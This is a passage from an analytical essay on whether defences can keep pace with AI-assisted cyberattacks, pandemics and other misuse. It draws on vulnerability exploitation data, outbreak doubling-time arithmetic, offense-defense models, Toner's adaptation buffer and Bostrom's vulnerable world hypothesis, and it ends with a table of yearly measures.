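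Much of the fall came before AI agents could do this work. Ezra and Zhang note that professional attackers were already exploiting flaws before they were fixed by 2024. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame organisations' difficulty in keeping up with fixes more than AI. Garrity found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly as many as in earlier periods, even though the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. That evidence ends before the August campaign and the rise in attacks that Britain's NCSC saw from September. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published at the end of September, found that AI was measurably changing how fast flaws are discovered and exploited.

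Fixing flaws faster doesn't help when attacks begin before a fix exists. In October, details of two critical flaws in PHP, a language that most websites use, leaked early, and attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before there was a fix. Attackers may now need only a hint to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it concerned. Open-source programmers usually keep a flaw quiet while they prepare a fix, which works only if attackers can't find the flaw from rumours.

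### An outbreak

Wuhan's authorities announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019 and locked the city down 23 days later. Qun Li and colleagues estimated in January 2020 that infections had been doubling every 7.4 days. At that rate, they would have increased about ninefold over those 23 days. Steven Sanche and colleagues later estimated a doubling time of 2.3 to 3.3 days. With a three-day doubling time, the increase would be about 200-fold.

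The value of acting sooner depends heavily on which estimate of the doubling time is right. Locking down three days sooner would have halved the number of infections at lockdown if they doubled every three days, but cut it by only a quarter if they doubled every 7.4 days. Better forecasting and faster checking help most against the fastest-spreading pathogens, when there is also the least time to persuade officials.

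Vaccines alone are too slow to contain a fast-spreading virus. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, and international health bodies now aim for 100 days. If infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, 100 infections would become more than 100 million in 60 days. If masks, distancing and cleaner air lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, 100 infections would become about 3,200 in 100 days. People would have to accept those measures early, so public trust affects whether a vaccine arrives in time.

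### When one success is enough

A defence can be fast and still let some attempts through. If n independent attempts get past it and each has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table starts with 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. The last column assumes a fraud in which every attempt does the same expected damage.

| Attempts stopped | Attempts left | Chance that at least one succeeds | Share of fraud losses prevented |
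|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | More than 99.99% | 0% |
| 50% | 500 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 90% | 100 | 63% | 90% |
| 99% | 10 | 10% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1% | 99.9% |

Stopping 90% of fraud would be an excellent result for a bank, but a government that stopped 90% of attempts to release a pandemic pathogen would probably still face a pandemic, because a single successful release could start one.

No single measure is likely to stop 99.9% of attempts, but three that each stop 90% would together reach that level if they failed independently. Safeguards on AI models, DNA screening and controls on equipment might come close. But suppose 1% of attackers avoid all three, perhaps because they work in a laboratory that already holds the pathogen. About 11 attempts then get through, and the chance of success is 10% rather than 1%. Finding the route that avoids every defence is therefore more useful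 than improving a defence that already works well.

The figure of 1,000 attempts is only an illustration, and the number of attackers matters as much as the defence. With ten attempts, stopping 90% lowers the chance of at least one success to 1%. Attempts may also not be independent. If everyone followed the same faulty instructions from the same model, they would tend to fail together, making a success less likely than the table implies. But AI could also raise p, the chance that each remaining attempt succeeds. With 100 attempts left, raising p from 1% to 5% increases the chance of at least one success from 63% to 99.4%. A defence also has to last, because a 1% risk every year adds up to about 39% over 50 years.

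### What happens when both sides invest more

If AI makes attackers and defenders equally better at their work, the result need not be a draw. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model a search for flaws in a piece of software. The software has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, at random and independently. The attacker can use only those the defender has missed, so the expected number is

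A × (N − D) / N

The middle column shows that with 100 flaws, more searching by both sides helps the attacker at first and then the defender. The right-hand column changes only the assumption about fixes, from defenders fixing everything they find to fixing 65% of it. The 65% figure is the share that organisations in the Qualys data had closed after 28 days.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix all they find | Usable if they fix 65% |
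|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 34 |
| 90 | 9 | 37 |
| 100 | 0 | 35 |

At low levels of search effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, but at high levels the defender has found nearly everything and the attacker has little left. When a third of the fixes are missing, the defender's advantage at high effort almost disappears. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but most software in use does gain new flaws. One of their refinements favours defenders, because if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, leaving the attacker fewer that the defender has missed.

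The result depends on saturation, which means defenders can eventually cover every point an attacker might use. Defenders could plausibly do this for a finished program, but they are unlikely to do it for propaganda, because propagandists can always make new false claims. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to later work. A vaccine typically covers one pathogen or a few related ones, and an attacker might choose or alter another. Clean indoor air and good masks come closer to saturation because they protect against many airborne pathogens at once.

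### Why defence might gain, and what holds it back

One general argument for defence is that checking is often easier than inventing. Comparing a DNA order with a list of known pathogens takes far less skill than designing a pathogen, and testing a proposed software fix is easier than devising one. The argument works when the defender can see the material and knows what to look for. Rumours, however, are harder to check than to invent, since anyone can make up a report of a closed polling station in seconds, but somebody has to telephone the polling station to check it.

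Defenders can also usually spend more on computing. A large software company can run the best models on its own code for months before releasing it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated network at a median cost of $168, and at that price $100,000 would pay for almost 600 practice attacks. But a town's waterworks may have neither the money nor anyone to read the results, and an attacker needs to pay for only one successful attack.

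AI could make the defences faster to build. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that tools for better reasoning were limited mainly by the quality of AI models two years earlier, but are now limited mainly by whether anyone invests in building them. As AI takes over more of the research and programming, developers could turn a large computing budget into a working tool much faster. The remaining limits would probably be computing power, people's willingness to adopt and trust the tools, and the difficulty of knowing whether a tool's answers are right.

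People are already struggling to keep up with reported flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that projects have closed programmes that paid outsiders to report flaws because they couldn't handle the backlog. It also cites Verizon's finding that the time organisations take to fully fix flaws rose from 32 days to 43. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses Claude to find flaws so that defenders can fix them, reported 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace only 126 to entries in the public catalogue of flaws. He takes this as a sign that the danger has been exaggerated, but it may equally mean that AI can find flaws much faster than people can confirm, fix and announce them.

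Adoption is uneven too. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, 59 days after Microsoft released a fix. AI makes slow adoption more dangerous. Ezra and Zhang argue that small organisations used to escape skilled, hands-on attacks because they weren't worth an expert's time, but AI has made such attacks cheap to run. The average improvement in defences is a poor measure of safety if attackers can easily switch to the organisations that are furthest behind.

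### Buying time and limiting the damage

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, suggests using the delay before a dangerous ability becomes widely available, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". The buffer begins when the best models show, or are clearly about to show, that something is possible, and ends when anyone can do it with a cheap or downloadable model. She argues that restricting the ability forever won't work because the cost of matching any fixed level of performance keeps falling. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or by forecasting the ability earlier.

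Suppose a defence takes 18 months to put in place, and downloadable models catch up with the best closed ones after eight months. The defence will be ten months late unless work on it starts ten months before the ability first appears. Toner's strategy therefore depends on good forecasts as well as a long enough lag. Experts expected AI to match virologists only after 2030, but it did so in April 2025, so their forecasts would have given defenders no head start. Toner wrote that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to helping novices make them. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models suggests that defenders had more time than that warning implied. Toner concedes that the buffers may be too short if several threats arrive within a few years.

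Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", put the gap at a few months at most. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they conclude that society should invest in resilience, its capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats adaptation as a necessary complement to limits on AI systems. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and have been free to download. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so the tools mainly strengthened defence. In biology, they favour screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI.

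Their argument assumes that defenders benefit at least as much as attackers from the same abilities, and that governments can pass laws, pay for improvements and coordinate many agencies. They admit that the American government isn't known for this. Resilience also relies partly on recovery and learning, which work better for fraud and most hacking than for a pandemic.

### If no defence exists

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers a technology against which no adequate protection is available. He imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would use such a bomb whatever the punishment, and he calls them the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, or over 8,000 worldwide. If each made one attempt with a 1% chance of success, keeping the chance of any attempt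 succeeding below 1% would mean stopping about 99.99% of them.

Persuasion wouldn't be enough either. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because halving is a small change compared with our uncertainty about how few such people a catastrophe would require, which spans several powers of ten. He concludes that surviving such a technology would require preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone who begins to prepare an attack. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's income.

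The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless policing or global government becomes far stronger. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, and he says almost nothing in his paper about the dangers of the surveillance he describes. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Their small number matters a great deal if the technology is hard to use, but less if one person is enough to cause the catastrophe.

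Whether the policing Bostrom describes would work also depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, whether others can observe the preparation, and whether it looks different from legitimate work. If an attack took ten minutes with household objects, even constant surveillance might be too slow. But if it took months and required unusual purchases, watching a few suppliers might give much of the same protection as watching everyone. Biological attacks currently look more like the second case, so Bostrom's argument doesn't yet justify mass surveillance. It does give a reason to keep checking whether preparing one is becoming quicker, easier or less visible.

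### What to measure each year

A single measure of defence can mislead. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. But victims discovered 52% of the break-ins themselves, up from 43%. Defenders may have become better at spotting ordinary intruders while spies became better at hiding, so it helps to track several measures with fixed definitions, collected by someone other than the companies being judged.

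| Measure | Latest figure | Defence is gaining if |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a note appears on a misleading post, compared with how fast posts are seen | About 9 hours by the estimate above and more than 15 by direct measurement, compared with 80 minutes for half of a typical post's views | The note's delay approaches the post's half-life |
| Money lost to fraud across all countries | No reliable total | Losses fall everywhere, not only where rules are strict |
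| Flaws under known attack that are still open after 28 days | 35%, up from 27% | The share falls |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | About 200 in half a year | The number falls while searches for attacks stay as thorough |
| Time intruders go unnoticed | Median of 14 days, up from 11 | It falls for both criminals and spies |
| Lag before open-weight models match closed ones, compared with the time a defence takes to put in place | 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 hacking tests, and narrower since | The lag is longer than the time the defence needs |
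| Dangerous DNA orders that suppliers refuse in surprise tests | About 97% of the likeliest designs flagged in a software test, which left out suppliers that don't screen | The share rises across all suppliers |
| Novices who complete virus-making tasks with the newest AI, compared with novices without it | 5.2% compared with 6.6%, using mid-2025 models | AI continues to add little |
| Time from the first infections to protective measures, in outbreaks and drills | About six weeks in Wuhan | It falls by at least one doubling time |
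| Serious warnings that lead to action before the harm | No published figure | The share rises without a flood of false alarms |
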